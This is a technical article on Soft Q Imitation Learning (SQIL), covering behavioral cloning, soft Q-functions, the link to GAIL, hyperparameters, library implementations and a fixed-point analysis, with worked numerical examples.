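# Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL): constant rewards and regularized behavioral cloning

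## Imitation learning and soft Q-functions

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) trains an agent to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's behavior. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) introduced it in *SQIL* as a small change to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent still learns by trial and error, but its reward is 1 on every recorded expert step and 0 on every step of its own. SQIL is a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner sees what an expert does but not the reward the expert is pursuing. Imitation is attractive when demonstrating a task is easier than defining a reward for it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give robotic grasping as an example and list autonomous driving, helicopter flight and game playing among the applications of imitation learning.

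### Decision processes and occupancy measures

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to a next state s'. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on s and a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward t steps from now has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which serves as an effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the agent in effect plans about 100 steps ahead. Some analyses instead use undiscounted episodes of a fixed length H.

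Demonstrations are transitions (s, a, s') that the expert generated by acting in the environment. They carry no reward labels. Since the reward is unknown, the learner needs some other measure of success, and the occupancy measure supplies one. It is the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy visits, with later visits discounted:

d_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The expected discounted reward of a policy π is the sum of d_π(s,a) r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, divided by 1−γ, where d_π is the policy's occupancy measure. So if d_π equals the expert's occupancy measure d_E, the agent and the expert earn the same expected reward under every reward function, including one that was never specified. The occupancy measure also determines the policy in the states the policy reaches, because π(a|s) is d_π(s,a) divided by the sum of d_π over all actions in state s. Ho and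 Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build their method on this correspondence, though they define the occupancy measure without the factor 1−γ.

### Behavioral cloning and compounding error

Behavioral cloning (BC) ignores all of this and treats imitation as supervised learning. It fits a policy to the demonstrated actions by minimizing

ℓ_BC = − Σ log π(a|s), summed over the demonstrated pairs (s,a).

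BC requires no interaction with the environment, but it trains on the states the expert visited, while the learned policy must act in the states its own actions lead to. For example, a driver who never leaves the lane provides no examples of steering back into it. A clone of that driver will eventually make a small error, reach a position near the edge of the road that isn't in its data, and have no guidance for choosing its next action.

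Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, calculate how a clone's errors compound over an episode of H steps. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error during the episode. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and spoils the remaining H−t+1 steps. With ε = 0.001, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 4.9 for H = 100 and about 18.8 for H = 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples it.

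The general bound has the same form. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a policy disagrees with the expert at a rate ε on the expert's states, and each step costs between 0 and 1, its extra cost is at most H²ε. Some problems attain this quadratic growth. The growth is linear if the learner matches the states the expert visits as well as its actions. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound of order εH for this case. Here ε measures how well the best possible critic can distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, averaged over time. Making that comparison requires running the learner's policy in the environment, which BC never does.

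The two bounds use ε for different quantities, which accounts for much of the contrast between them, as an example from Swamy and colleagues shows. In their CLIFF problem, one wrong action drops the agent into a bad state forever. If a learner takes the wrong action at the first step with probability p and otherwise behaves perfectly, it loses pH on average. Its rate of disagreement on the expert's states is only p/H, since it errs at one step out of H, and the quadratic bound gives H² × p/H = pH. The error in matching visits is about p, because it includes all the time spent at the bottom of the cliff, so the linear bound also gives pH. Matching visits has the better guarantee because a small ε is a much stronger condition there, and harder to achieve. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, find the same split in the discounted setting, with 1/(1−γ)²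 for BC and 1/(1−γ) for occupancy matching, but add that this does not make occupancy matching better overall.

Later work by Foster and colleagues narrows the conditions under which BC has weak guarantees. They analyze BC with the logarithmic loss above, for an expert that always takes the same action in a given state. If the learner's policy class contains the expert and shares parameters across time steps, as neural networks normally do, the bound on lost reward grows only linearly in H. It grows quadratically if each time step has a separate policy. For experts that randomize, the number of demonstrations needed also grows quadratically in the worst case. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward normalized, the gap to the expert did not grow with the horizon.

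Those results assume perfect model classes. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which studies imitation under partial observation, reports that BC depends strongly on the horizon and suggests that the more basic cause may be a policy class that cannot represent the expert, rather than too few samples. In robotic control, error can grow faster than quadratically. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) constructs problems in which the error of a policy that sees only the current state compounds as 2^H. Rajaraman and colleagues show that in small finite problems, querying the expert does not improve on the quadratic worst case, but full knowledge of the environment's transition probabilities improves it to order H^1.5 or better. SQIL cannot query the expert, but unlike BC it can act in the environment and so learn where actions lead.

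### Soft Q-functions and temperature

Reinforcement learning usually represents the consequences of actions by a Q-function, the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s. SQIL uses a variant from entropy-regularized (or maximum entropy) reinforcement learning, where the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus is the entropy of the policy in each state it visits, multiplied by a temperature τ. The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward plus these future bonuses. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, show that for the optimal policy it satisfies the soft Bellman equation

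Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')],

where the expectation runs over next states and V is the soft value,

V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

The optimal policy is then the softmax of Q(s,a)/τ over actions, π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ).

In a state with two actions whose Q-values are 2 and 1, the exponentials at τ = 1 are 7.389 and 2.718, which sum to 10.107. The first action has probability 7.389/10.107 = 0.731, and the soft value V is log 10.107 = 2.313. V is higher than the better action's Q-value because it includes the entropy bonus. The average Q-value under the policy is 1.731 and the entropy is 0.582, which add up to 2.313. The same Q-values give quite different behavior at other temperatures.

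| Temperature τ | Soft value V | Probability of first action | Probability of second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.444 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 2.313 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 2.063 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | 2.000 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

As τ falls to zero, V approaches the ordinary maximum over actions and the policy becomes greedy. The policy depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so a reward of 1 at temperature 0.1 gives the same policy as a reward of 10 at temperature 1. Reddy and colleagues write SQIL at temperature 1, where V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) and the entropy bonus is substantial. With two actions in every state, no reward and γ = 0.99, an agent has a soft value of log 2/(1−γ), or about 69, while a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100.

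The softmax also allows BC to train a Q-function. At temperature 1, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and substituting this into the cloning loss gives a loss on Q alone. If both Q-values in the example rise by 50, V also rises by 50, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. Cloning therefore constrains only the differences between Q-values within a state, not their overall level, which should reflect whether the state leads to good outcomes. The loss also doesn't include the next state, s'. Reddy and colleagues note that the resulting Q may take arbitrary values in states outside the demonstrations.

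### Learning Q from stored transitions

The soft Bellman equation ties Q to the dynamics, and an algorithm can enforce it one transition at a time. For a set of transitions D and a constant reward r, the squared soft Bellman error is

δ²(D,r) = the mean over (s,a,s') in D of (Q(s,a) − r − γV(s'))².

The equation has to hold for every state and action, so a transition from an expert or an older version of the agent is just as good a sample of where action a leads from state s as one from the current agent. Methods that use this fact are called off-policy because they learn about one policy from data that another generated. They keep past transitions in a replay buffer and draw a random batch from it for each update. SQIL depends on off-policy learning, which lets its agent use expert transitions in the buffer without reaching those states itself. With continuous actions, the sum inside V becomes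 an integral that is hard to compute, so methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC) train a separate network to choose the actions.

Gradient descent can reduce δ² in two ways. The full gradient differentiates everything that depends on the parameters and gives 2e(∇Q(s,a) − γ∇V(s')), where e = Q(s,a) − r − γV(s') is the error on one transition. The semi-gradient treats the target r + γV(s') as fixed within each update and gives 2e∇Q(s,a). *Dual RL* (2023) makes explicit that the target still changes between updates as the parameters change.

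For example, suppose each Q-value is a separate table entry that starts at zero, s' has two actions, r = 1, γ = 0.99 and the step size is 0.1. Then V(s') = log 2 = 0.693, the target is 1.686 and e = −1.686. A semi-gradient step raises Q(s,a) to 0.337 and changes nothing else. A full-gradient step makes the same change and also lowers both Q-values in s' to −0.167, so it reduces the error partly by lowering the value of the state that the rewarded action led to.

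Full gradients have another problem when the environment is random. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) distinguishes the true Bellman error, which averages over next states, from the temporal-difference error, which uses one sampled next state. The mean squared temporal-difference error exceeds the squared Bellman error by γ² times the variance of V(s'). Following the full gradient on sampled transitions therefore also reduces this variance, which is unintended. Correcting for this requires two independent next states sampled from the same s and a. The semi-gradient avoids the problem because it treats the target as fixed, which makes the extra term a constant.

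*Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson, 2019) reviews older comparisons and reports that semi-gradient methods are fast but can diverge with off-policy data or neural networks, while full-gradient methods converge under mild conditions but usually slowly. In the paper's own tests on a simulated walker, every variant failed when the full-gradient share was large, but a share of 5 percent worked well with suitable stabilization. Deep reinforcement learning now mostly uses semi-gradients, and *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the well-known algorithms DQN, SAC and PPO as examples. The distinction matters for any claim that SQIL is equivalent to another method, because an algebraic identity between two losses may hold for their full gradients but fail for the semi-gradient updates used in practice.

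### Generative adversarial imitation

The main alternative to cloning when SQIL appeared was Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's, and rewards the agent for pairs that look like the expert's. Training alternates between the two networks. Let D(s,a) be the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the expert (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention). For a fixed agent and equal amounts of data from each side, the best discriminator is D = d_E/(d_E + d_π). An agent trained against this discriminator minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between d_π and d_E, a measure of distance that is zero only when the two are equal. The agent's reward is −log(1−D). For a pair that the expert visits twice as often as the agent, D is 2/3 and the reward is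 1.10. Once the agent visits the pair equally often, D is 1/2 and the reward drops to 0.69, even though the expert's data haven't changed. In Ho and Ermon's harder simulated control tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70 percent of expert performance, and on a humanoid body it matched the expert while BC stayed below 60 percent. It needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert had. Reddy and colleagues considered adversarial training difficult to implement and use, so they designed SQIL to work without a discriminator.

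## How SQIL trains a policy from constant rewards

SQIL needs no discriminator because its reward does not measure how closely a step resembles the expert's. The reward depends only on who took the step. Reddy and colleagues, who presented the method at the ICLR conference in 2020, say that a few small changes turn any standard Q-learning or off-policy actor-critic algorithm into SQIL. With discrete actions, the procedure is:

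1. Put every expert transition (s, a, s') into the replay buffer with reward 1.
2. Let the agent act, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a). Add its transitions to the buffer with reward 0, and ignore any reward from the environment.
3. Draw a batch, half from the expert's transitions and half from the agent's.
4. Take a gradient step on the loss δ²(D_demo, 1) + λ_samp δ²(D_samp, 0), where D_demo holds the expert's transitions and D_samp the agent's.
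5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until Q converges.

The first term of the loss pulls Q(s,a) toward 1 + γV(s') on expert transitions. The second term pulls it toward γV(s') on the agent's transitions, with a relative weight of λ_samp. The imitation policy is the softmax of the final Q. SQIL does not need to start from a cloned policy, and Reddy and colleagues trained it from scratch in all their experiments.

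The equal split in step 3 matters because the demonstrations are fixed while the agent's data keep growing. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 expert transitions and a million from the agent, and each batch has 256 transitions. Uniform sampling would draw about one expert transition every four batches, so very few of the sampled transitions would have a reward of 1. An equal split draws 128 expert transitions per batch, so each one is sampled about once every 8 updates, compared with about once every 7,800 for each agent transition. The split also makes the average error over the batch proportional to the loss with λ_samp = 1, since each δ² is a mean over its own data.

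In their abstract, Reddy and colleagues describe the reward as 1 for taking the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 for all other behavior. The algorithm itself is slightly different, giving 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to every step the agent takes, without checking whether they match. An agent that copies the expert perfectly still receives 0 for its own steps, so the average reward for expert behavior falls as the agent improves. By contrast, random expert distillation, another fixed-reward method from 2019, computes the reward from the state-action pair itself.

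### Learning from rewards the agent never collects

SQIL gives a reward of 0 to every transition the agent generates. An on-policy method improves a policy using only the rewards that policy has just collected, so it would have nothing to learn from. *Generalize and Guide* (2026), which uses SQIL as a baseline for learning from few demonstrations, accordingly lists an off-policy algorithm as a requirement.

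Because SQIL learns off-policy, the expert's transitions raise Q at the demonstrated state-action pairs even if the agent never reaches them. An agent transition that ends in a demonstrated state s' then has a positive target, γV(s'), although its own reward is 0. A transition that ends where this one starts also has a positive target, discounted by another factor of γ.

The effect appears in a world with two states, A and B, where the agent can either stay or move to the other state. The expert always stays in A, so the demonstrations don't cover B, and the agent's own data cover the other three state-action pairs. Let γ = 0.9 and use greedy values, so that V is the larger Q-value in each state. Staying in A forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Moving from B to A earns no immediate reward and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in B for one step before moving to A is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1,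 as is leaving A and then returning.

If all Q-values start at zero and the learner applies the Bellman equation to every pair in repeated sweeps, the values grow as follows.

| Sweep | Stay in A (expert's action) | Leave A | Return from B | Stay in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.81 | 1.71 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 4.61 | 5.51 | 4.61 |
| Limit | 10 | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 |

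The preference for returning reaches its full size of 0.9 on the second sweep, long before the values settle. Behavioral cloning does not learn this preference, because its loss has no term for B. If the Q-values are stored in a table and start out equal, the cloned policy returns from B half the time. If they come from a neural network, its action in B is a side effect of fitting the expert's action in A.

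Both sources of data are necessary because only the expert's transitions carry reward, and only the agent's include a transition from B back to A. The agent must therefore try the action that leads back at least once. In large problems, the agent may never land exactly on a demonstrated state, so the network also has to generalize from demonstrated states to similar ones. If the discount factor γ is 0, both actions in B are worth 0, and the agent no longer prefers the one that leads back to A. When Reddy and colleagues set γ to 0 in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the success rate from unfamiliar starting positions fell by more than half.

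*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test on a small problem, the Loop MDP. Episodes last 100 steps. From the starting state s₀, one action leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and a single action takes the agent from s₂ to s₁. The one expert trajectory used for training went to s₁ and never visited s₂. Over five random seeds, behavioral cloning earned an average reward of 54 ± 5, while SQIL earned 100 ± 0. The cloned policy chose the wrong action in s₂ and earned nothing there, so it missed nearly all the reward in about half of its episodes.

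This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the problem is easy. An agent that takes the expert's first action lands in s₂ half the time, so it has many chances to discover the way back. The test also does not distinguish SQIL from other methods that learn from the dynamics, since Garg and colleagues' own algorithm scored 100 ± 0 too.

### Continuous actions

For tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the torque on each joint of a robot, Reddy and colleagues build SQIL on SAC, with a critic network that estimates Q and an actor network that chooses actions. For each transition in the batch, the actor samples an action a' in the next state s'. The critic then moves Q(s,a) toward

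r + γ (Q(s',a') − τ log π(a'|s')),

with r = 1 for expert transitions and r = 0 for the agent's. The actor in turn learns to choose actions with high Q-values while keeping some randomness. The buffer and the even split are the same as before. Reddy and colleagues tested this version on two simulated bodies, a humanoid with 17 degrees of freedom and a running "half-cheetah" with 6, and removed the randomness from the learned policy for evaluation.

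The SAC version only approximates the original loss. The term in parentheses, averaged over a', is the soft value of the current actor, which equals V only if the actor matches the softmax of Q. For example, if two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1 at temperature 1, V is 2.313. If the actor still chooses each with equal probability, its average Q-value is 1.5 and its entropy is 0.693, so the critic's target uses 2.193 on average instead of 2.313. An actor that lags behind the critic therefore lowers the targets on both expert and agent transitions.

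Later work often builds SQIL on SAC. *IL-SOAR* (2025) does so for a SQIL baseline that keeps expert and agent transitions in one buffer. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) uses SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0 but first adjusts the agent's inputs for hidden variables that could make an irrelevant feature seem to cause the expert's actions.

### Choosing the hyperparameters

Reddy and colleagues set λ_samp to 1 in most tasks, but to 0.01 in Car Racing, a driving game with image inputs, and to 10⁻⁶ in Lunar Lander. They do not explain the two exceptions. The number of demonstrations cannot be the whole reason, because they used λ_samp = 1 for the Atari games, which had 20 demonstration episodes each, as Car Racing did.

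If every Q-value has its own table entry, λ_samp, the weight on the agent's term in the loss, does not change the target for a state-action pair that occurs only in the agent's data. The target is γV(s') at any positive weight, although the Q-value approaches it more slowly when the weight is small. For a pair that occurs in both sets of data, a small weight keeps the average reward closer to 1. A neural network shares parameters across states, so a small weight lets it fit the expert's transitions at the expense of accuracy on the agent's. Even a weight of one millionth is very different from zero, however. When Reddy and colleagues removed the agent's term from the loss, success in Lunar Lander from unfamiliar starting positions fell from 89 percent to 12 percent.

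Many implementations have no λ_samp setting and instead control the balance through the mix of expert and agent data in each batch. If a fraction p of the batch comes from the expert and the loss is a plain average, the implied weight is λ_samp = (1−p)/p. An even split gives 1, and a weight of 0.01 corresponds to a batch of about 99 percent expert data. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses 100 expert and 100 agent transitions per batch and counts no hyperparameters for SQIL beyond those of SAC. In *Generalize and Guide*, half of each batch comes from demonstrations of the target task, 40 percent from the agent, and 10 percent from demonstrations of other tasks, which receive reward 0 like the agent's data. These extra demonstrations cover more of the environment early in training, when the agent has seen little of it.

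The right balance also depends on the amount of expert data. *Value from Observations* (2025) tests an offline version of SQIL, which learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. With few expert actions available, this version needed a higher value of the parameter that mixes expert data with other data, to avoid overfitting to those actions.

The temperature determines how strongly the policy favors actions with higher Q-values. In the two-state example, a greedy policy always returns from B to A. At temperature 1, solving the soft Bellman equation with the same rewards gives a policy that returns with probability 0.665. It also leaves A with probability 0.156 at each step, so in the long run the agent spends about 81 percent of its time in A, compared with 100 percent for the expert. At temperature 0.2, the probability of returning is 0.989 and the agent almost never leaves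 A. The temperature of 1 in SQIL's equations therefore matters when the rewards are 0 and 1, and many implementers depart from it. *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator* (2024) starts SAC's temperature at 0.2 and adjusts it during training. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* leaves the entropy term out of the actor's update because including it made no difference to performance.

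The size of the replay buffer affects which agent behavior receives a reward of 0. When the buffer is full, Reddy and colleagues delete the agent's oldest transitions, as is standard, but they never delete demonstrations. The half of the batch with reward 0 therefore comes from the agent's recent behavior if the buffer is small, and also includes the less skilled behavior of much earlier policies if it is large.

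SQIL's performance can decline late in training, and it is hard to tell when to stop. The algorithm runs until Q converges, but an agent can have a small Bellman error and still imitate badly, because a small error only means that the Q-values are consistent with the constant rewards. The rewards the agent collects don't help either, since they are always 0. In their continuous-control tests, Reddy and colleagues report SQIL's best performance over 10 consecutive training episodes, and for Lunar Lander the best success rate over 100. Choosing the best episodes requires the task's true reward, which an imitation learner does not normally have. *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator* instead trains for a fixed 500 episodes, and *Generalize and Guide* trains until convergence.

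### Software implementations

Software called SQIL does not always use soft Q-learning. For example, the version in `imitation`, an open-source Python library from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, runs by default on DQN, the standard deep Q-learning algorithm, whose target is r + γ max Q(s',a') with no entropy bonus. The maintainers warn in the documentation that the word "soft" could be misleading. In the two-state example, this version would learn the greedy values in the table above. But a greedy policy cannot reproduce an expert that randomizes, and without the softmax, SQIL's formal link to behavioral cloning no longer applies.

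In the imitation source code, SQIL uses DQN by default, but the base algorithm is an argument that can be any off-policy method. Comments on the replay buffer name SAC and TD3 (another actor-critic method) as alternatives. The documentation and the project's feature table list SQIL as suitable for discrete actions only, which describes the default. Choosing SAC restores the entropy bonus and support for continuous actions. The buffer stores demonstrations separately, overwrites the agent's rewards with 0 and splits each batch in half, with no λ_samp setting. The documentation's example trains for 1,000 steps on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, with a note that matching the expert takes 1,000,000.

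The imitation library added SQIL as a beta feature in version 1.0.0 on October 31, 2023, according to its *Release Notes* (2023). Development has since slowed. As of mid-2026, the newest version in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation* was 1.0.1, which fixes a bug on machines with several processing devices and has no listed changes to SQIL. According to an Ecosyste.ms record from March 2025, the repository was last updated on January 7 of that year.

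DI-engine, another open-source library, stays closer to the original. Its target uses the soft value with an adjustable temperature, and its updates are semi-gradient steps. The agent samples actions from the softmax but sometimes picks one uniformly at random to explore more. Unlike in the usual setting, a trained expert model keeps generating demonstrations while the agent learns, so DI-engine's scores are hard to compare with results from a small, fixed set of recordings.

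A third variant served as a baseline in a Minecraft competition. In a forum thread titled *"Baseline PFRL SQIL" dose not use Soft Q Learning or Soft Actor Critic*, one user asked where the code used soft Q-learning. A respondent said that it was in the calculation of the targets, inside a modified DQN. The respondent inferred that the temperature was fixed at 1 because the code had no setting for it. The baseline grouped the game's continuous actions into clusters so that the agent could choose from a discrete set.

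## The effective reward once the agent's data resemble the expert's

SQIL gives expert transitions a reward of 1 and the agent's transitions a reward of 0. These rewards rarely conflict early in training because the agent seldom does what the expert did. As the agent improves, its buffer fills with transitions that match the demonstrations but have a reward of 0. Q(s,a) has only one value for each state-action pair, so fitting both rewards produces an average of them. This average is the effective reward, and it determines which policy SQIL can converge to.

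### Combining the two labels

Suppose Q is a table with a separate entry for each pair. Let d_E be the fraction of expert transitions that start from the pair (s,a), and d_π the fraction of agent transitions that do. Expert and agent act in the same environment, so taking a in s has the same expected future value for both, y = γE[V(s')]. Hold y fixed, as a semi-gradient update does. Apart from a constant, the SQIL loss at this pair is

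d_E (Q − 1 − y)² + λ_samp d_π (Q − y)².

Its derivative is zero when d_E (Q − 1 − y) + λ_samp d_π (Q − y) = 0, and solving for Q gives

Q = y + d_E/(d_E + λ_samp d_π).

The fraction on the right is the effective reward. It is 1 for a pair that only the expert visits and 0 for a pair that only the agent visits. When both visit a pair equally often, it is 1/(1 + λ_samp).

| Agent's visits relative to expert's | Effective reward, λ_samp = 1 | Effective reward, λ_samp = 0.01 |
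|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Half as many | 0.667 | 0.995 |
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| Twice as many | 0.333 | 0.980 |
| 100 times as many | 0.010 | 0.500 |

Reddy and colleagues point out this decay and say that drawing half of each batch from the expert keeps the effective reward at or above 1/(1 + λ_samp). This bound holds only for pairs that the agent visits no more often than the expert does, but the even split still prevents a much larger decay. In the earlier example of a buffer with 1,000 agent transitions for each expert one, uniform sampling has the same effect as λ_samp = 1,000, and a perfect imitator would have an effective reward of about 0.001.

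The conflict between labels also sets a lower limit on the loss. With λ_samp = 1, the best Q-value still leaves an error of d_E d_π/(d_E + d_π) at each pair. Summed over all pairs, this is 0 if the agent and expert never visit the same pair, and 0.5 if they behave identically. Reddy and colleagues report that the decay does not harm performance if training stops once the loss has converged to a minimum, and show training curves from two random seeds as support. But the lowest achievable loss rises as imitation improves, so a very low loss may mean that the agent's behavior is still easy to distinguish from the expert's.

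### The link to GAIL's discriminator

With λ_samp = 1, the effective reward is d_E/(d_E + d_π), which is also the output of GAIL's best discriminator. The two agree because SQIL labels expert transitions 1 and the agent's transitions 0, and least-squares regression on these labels estimates the probability that a transition at a given state-action pair came from the expert. SQIL learns this probability as part of its Q-function, without training a second network.

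Other values of λ_samp correspond to a classifier trained on unequal numbers of expert and agent samples. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) gives the general formula, in which the classifier's log-odds are the log density ratio, here log(d_E/d_π), plus the log of the ratio of expert to agent samples. Setting λ_samp to 0.01 is like training on 100 expert samples for every agent sample, which adds log 100, or 4.6, to the log-odds everywhere.

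SQIL and GAIL still give different rewards. GAIL's reward is −log(1−D), where D is the discriminator's output, while SQIL's effective reward is D itself. For a state-action pair that the expert visits ten times as often as the agent, SQIL's effective reward is 0.909 and GAIL's is 2.40. GAIL's reward grows without limit as the agent's visits become rarer, while SQIL's never exceeds 1.

### What the idealized method minimizes

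SQIL's effective reward depends on the agent's own behavior, so changing the policy changes the reward, which changes the best policy. If this process settles, the final policy must be optimal for the reward its own data produce. Reddy and colleagues say they have not proved that SQIL matches the expert's state occupancy, even with unlimited demonstrations. But a short calculation shows where the process can settle in an idealized case with λ_samp = 1.

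The calculation assumes that Q is a table, that all expectations are exact, and that the agent's half of the data comes entirely from its current policy. It also treats the data frequencies d_E and d_π as discounted occupancy measures, but the two differ in practice because a buffer weights early and late steps equally. They agree if episodes end with probability 1−γ at each step, as in Arenz and Neumann's setup.

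1. For a fixed reward r, soft Q-learning finds the policy whose occupancy measure d maximizes Σ d r + τH(d), where H(d) = −Σ d log π is the policy's average entropy.
2. At a fixed point, r must equal d_E/(d_E + d), with d the occupancy measure of that same policy.
3. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. From the expert's occupancy measure to an equal mixture of expert and agent, it is KL(d_E ‖ (d_E + d)/2) = Σ d_E log(2d_E/(d_E + d)).
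4. The derivative of this divergence with respect to d(s,a) is −d_E/(d_E + d), which is minus the effective reward.

A fixed point therefore satisfies the same first-order condition as the minimum of

KL(d_E ‖ (d_E + d_π)/2) − τH(d_π).

This function is convex in the occupancy measure, so any point that satisfies the condition is a minimum. Ho and Ermon prove that the entropy is strictly concave and that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so for any positive temperature the idealized method has exactly one fixed point. As the temperature falls to zero, the entropy term disappears and the fixed point approaches the expert's occupancy measure.

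Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) use the same idea in general form in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. They show that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can minimize any convex function of the occupancy measure if its reward is the negative gradient of that function, updated as the policy changes.

GAIL minimizes a closely related quantity, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Ho and Ermon write as the sum of KL(d_E ‖ m) and KL(d_π ‖ m), where m is the equal mixture of d_E and d_π. Idealized SQIL minimizes only the first term. Both methods would match the expert exactly at zero temperature, but at higher temperatures they trade off imitation and entropy differently. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) minimizes a χ² divergence to the same mixture, and its optimal reward is proportional to 2r − 1, where r is SQIL's effective reward.

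### A worked example with two actions

How close the fixed point is to the expert can be seen in a world with one state and two actions. Both actions lead back to the same state, so they have the same future value, and only the difference in their effective rewards matters. If the agent takes action 1 with probability p, the fixed point satisfies

log(p/(1−p)) = (r₁ − r₂)/τ,

where r₁ and r₂ are the effective rewards of the two actions at λ_samp = 1.

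If the expert always takes action 1, then r₁ = 1/(1+p) and r₂ = 0. At temperature 1 the solution is p = 0.647, where r₁ = 0.607 and the softmax of 0.607 and 0 gives action 1 probability 0.647. If the expert takes action 1 only 80 percent of the time, then r₁ = 0.8/(0.8+p) and r₂ = 0.2/(1.2−p). The solution at the same temperature is p = 0.567, with effective rewards of 0.585 and 0.316.

| Temperature τ | p if the expert always takes action 1 | p if the expert takes it 80% of the time |
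|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.647 | 0.567 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.729 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.791 |
| Limit as τ falls to 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

At temperature 1, the idealized agent imitates both experts poorly, mostly because of the entropy bonus. For the expert that always takes action 1, a reward that stayed at 1 for the expert's action would give p = 0.731, and the decay in the reward lowers this only to 0.647. Minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the same entropy bonus would give 0.707. Ho and Ermon avoided most of this problem in their GAIL experiments by using an entropy bonus on only one task.

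The decay helps with the expert that randomizes. A fixed reward of 1 for every demonstrated action would make both actions equally good, and the agent would choose each half the time at any temperature. Under SQIL, an agent that takes action 2 too often lowers r₂ relative to r₁, which pushes p back up. At low temperatures, even a small difference between the rewards has a large effect on the policy, so p ends up close to 0.8.

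A smaller λ_samp weakens this correction. With λ_samp = 0.01 and an expert that always takes action 1, p improves from 0.647 to 0.730 at temperature 1. But for the 80 percent expert at temperature 0.1, p falls from 0.729 to 0.539. It still approaches 0.8 as the temperature goes to zero, but the temperature must be far lower to get near that limit. In this example, a small λ_samp helps when the expert always acts the same way, but makes it harder to copy an expert that randomizes.

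Decay also changes the earlier example with states A and B, where the agent spent about 81 percent of its time in A at temperature 1. If episodes start in A and the reward for staying there depends on the agent's own visits, that reward settles at about 0.65 instead of 1. The probability of returning from B falls from 0.665 to 0.597, and the agent spends about 70 percent of its time in A.

These small examples exaggerate the difficulty for tasks where mistakes have lasting consequences. With γ = 0.99 and an effective reward of 0.5, a mistake that keeps the agent away from the expert's states forever reduces the total discounted reward by about 50. Unless the mistake also leads to states with much more entropy, the softmax policy gives it almost no probability, even at temperature 1. A mistake that the agent can undo on the next step reduces the total far less, and at temperature 1 the agent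 will make it often.

### Random labels and convergence

In an appendix to the IQ-Learn paper, Garg and colleagues argue that SQIL has no unique point of convergence. In their framework, the best reward for a fixed policy satisfies φ'(r) = d_π/d_E, where the concave function φ determines which distance the method minimizes. The reward for a state-action pair therefore depends only on how often the agent and the expert visit it. In SQIL, the reward instead depends on whether a sample came from the expert or the agent. Garg and colleagues conclude that SQIL's solution shifts randomly with the sampling, which can cause numerical instability near convergence.

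Their description is accurate for individual labels, but the minimum of the loss depends on the average label. That average is a fixed function of the two visit frequencies, 1/(1 + λ_samp d_π/d_E). When λ_samp = 1, it also satisfies their condition with φ(r) = log r − r, because φ′(r) = 1/r − 1 equals d_π/d_E when r is the effective reward. Random labels therefore do not rule out a unique fixed point, and the idealized method has one at any positive temperature.

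Garg and colleagues have a stronger case on instability. If the effective reward at a state-action pair is r, the variance of the label there is r(1−r). This is close to zero while the agent and expert behave differently. When λ_samp = 1, a successful imitator ends up at r = 0.5, so the variance reaches its maximum of 0.25 near convergence.

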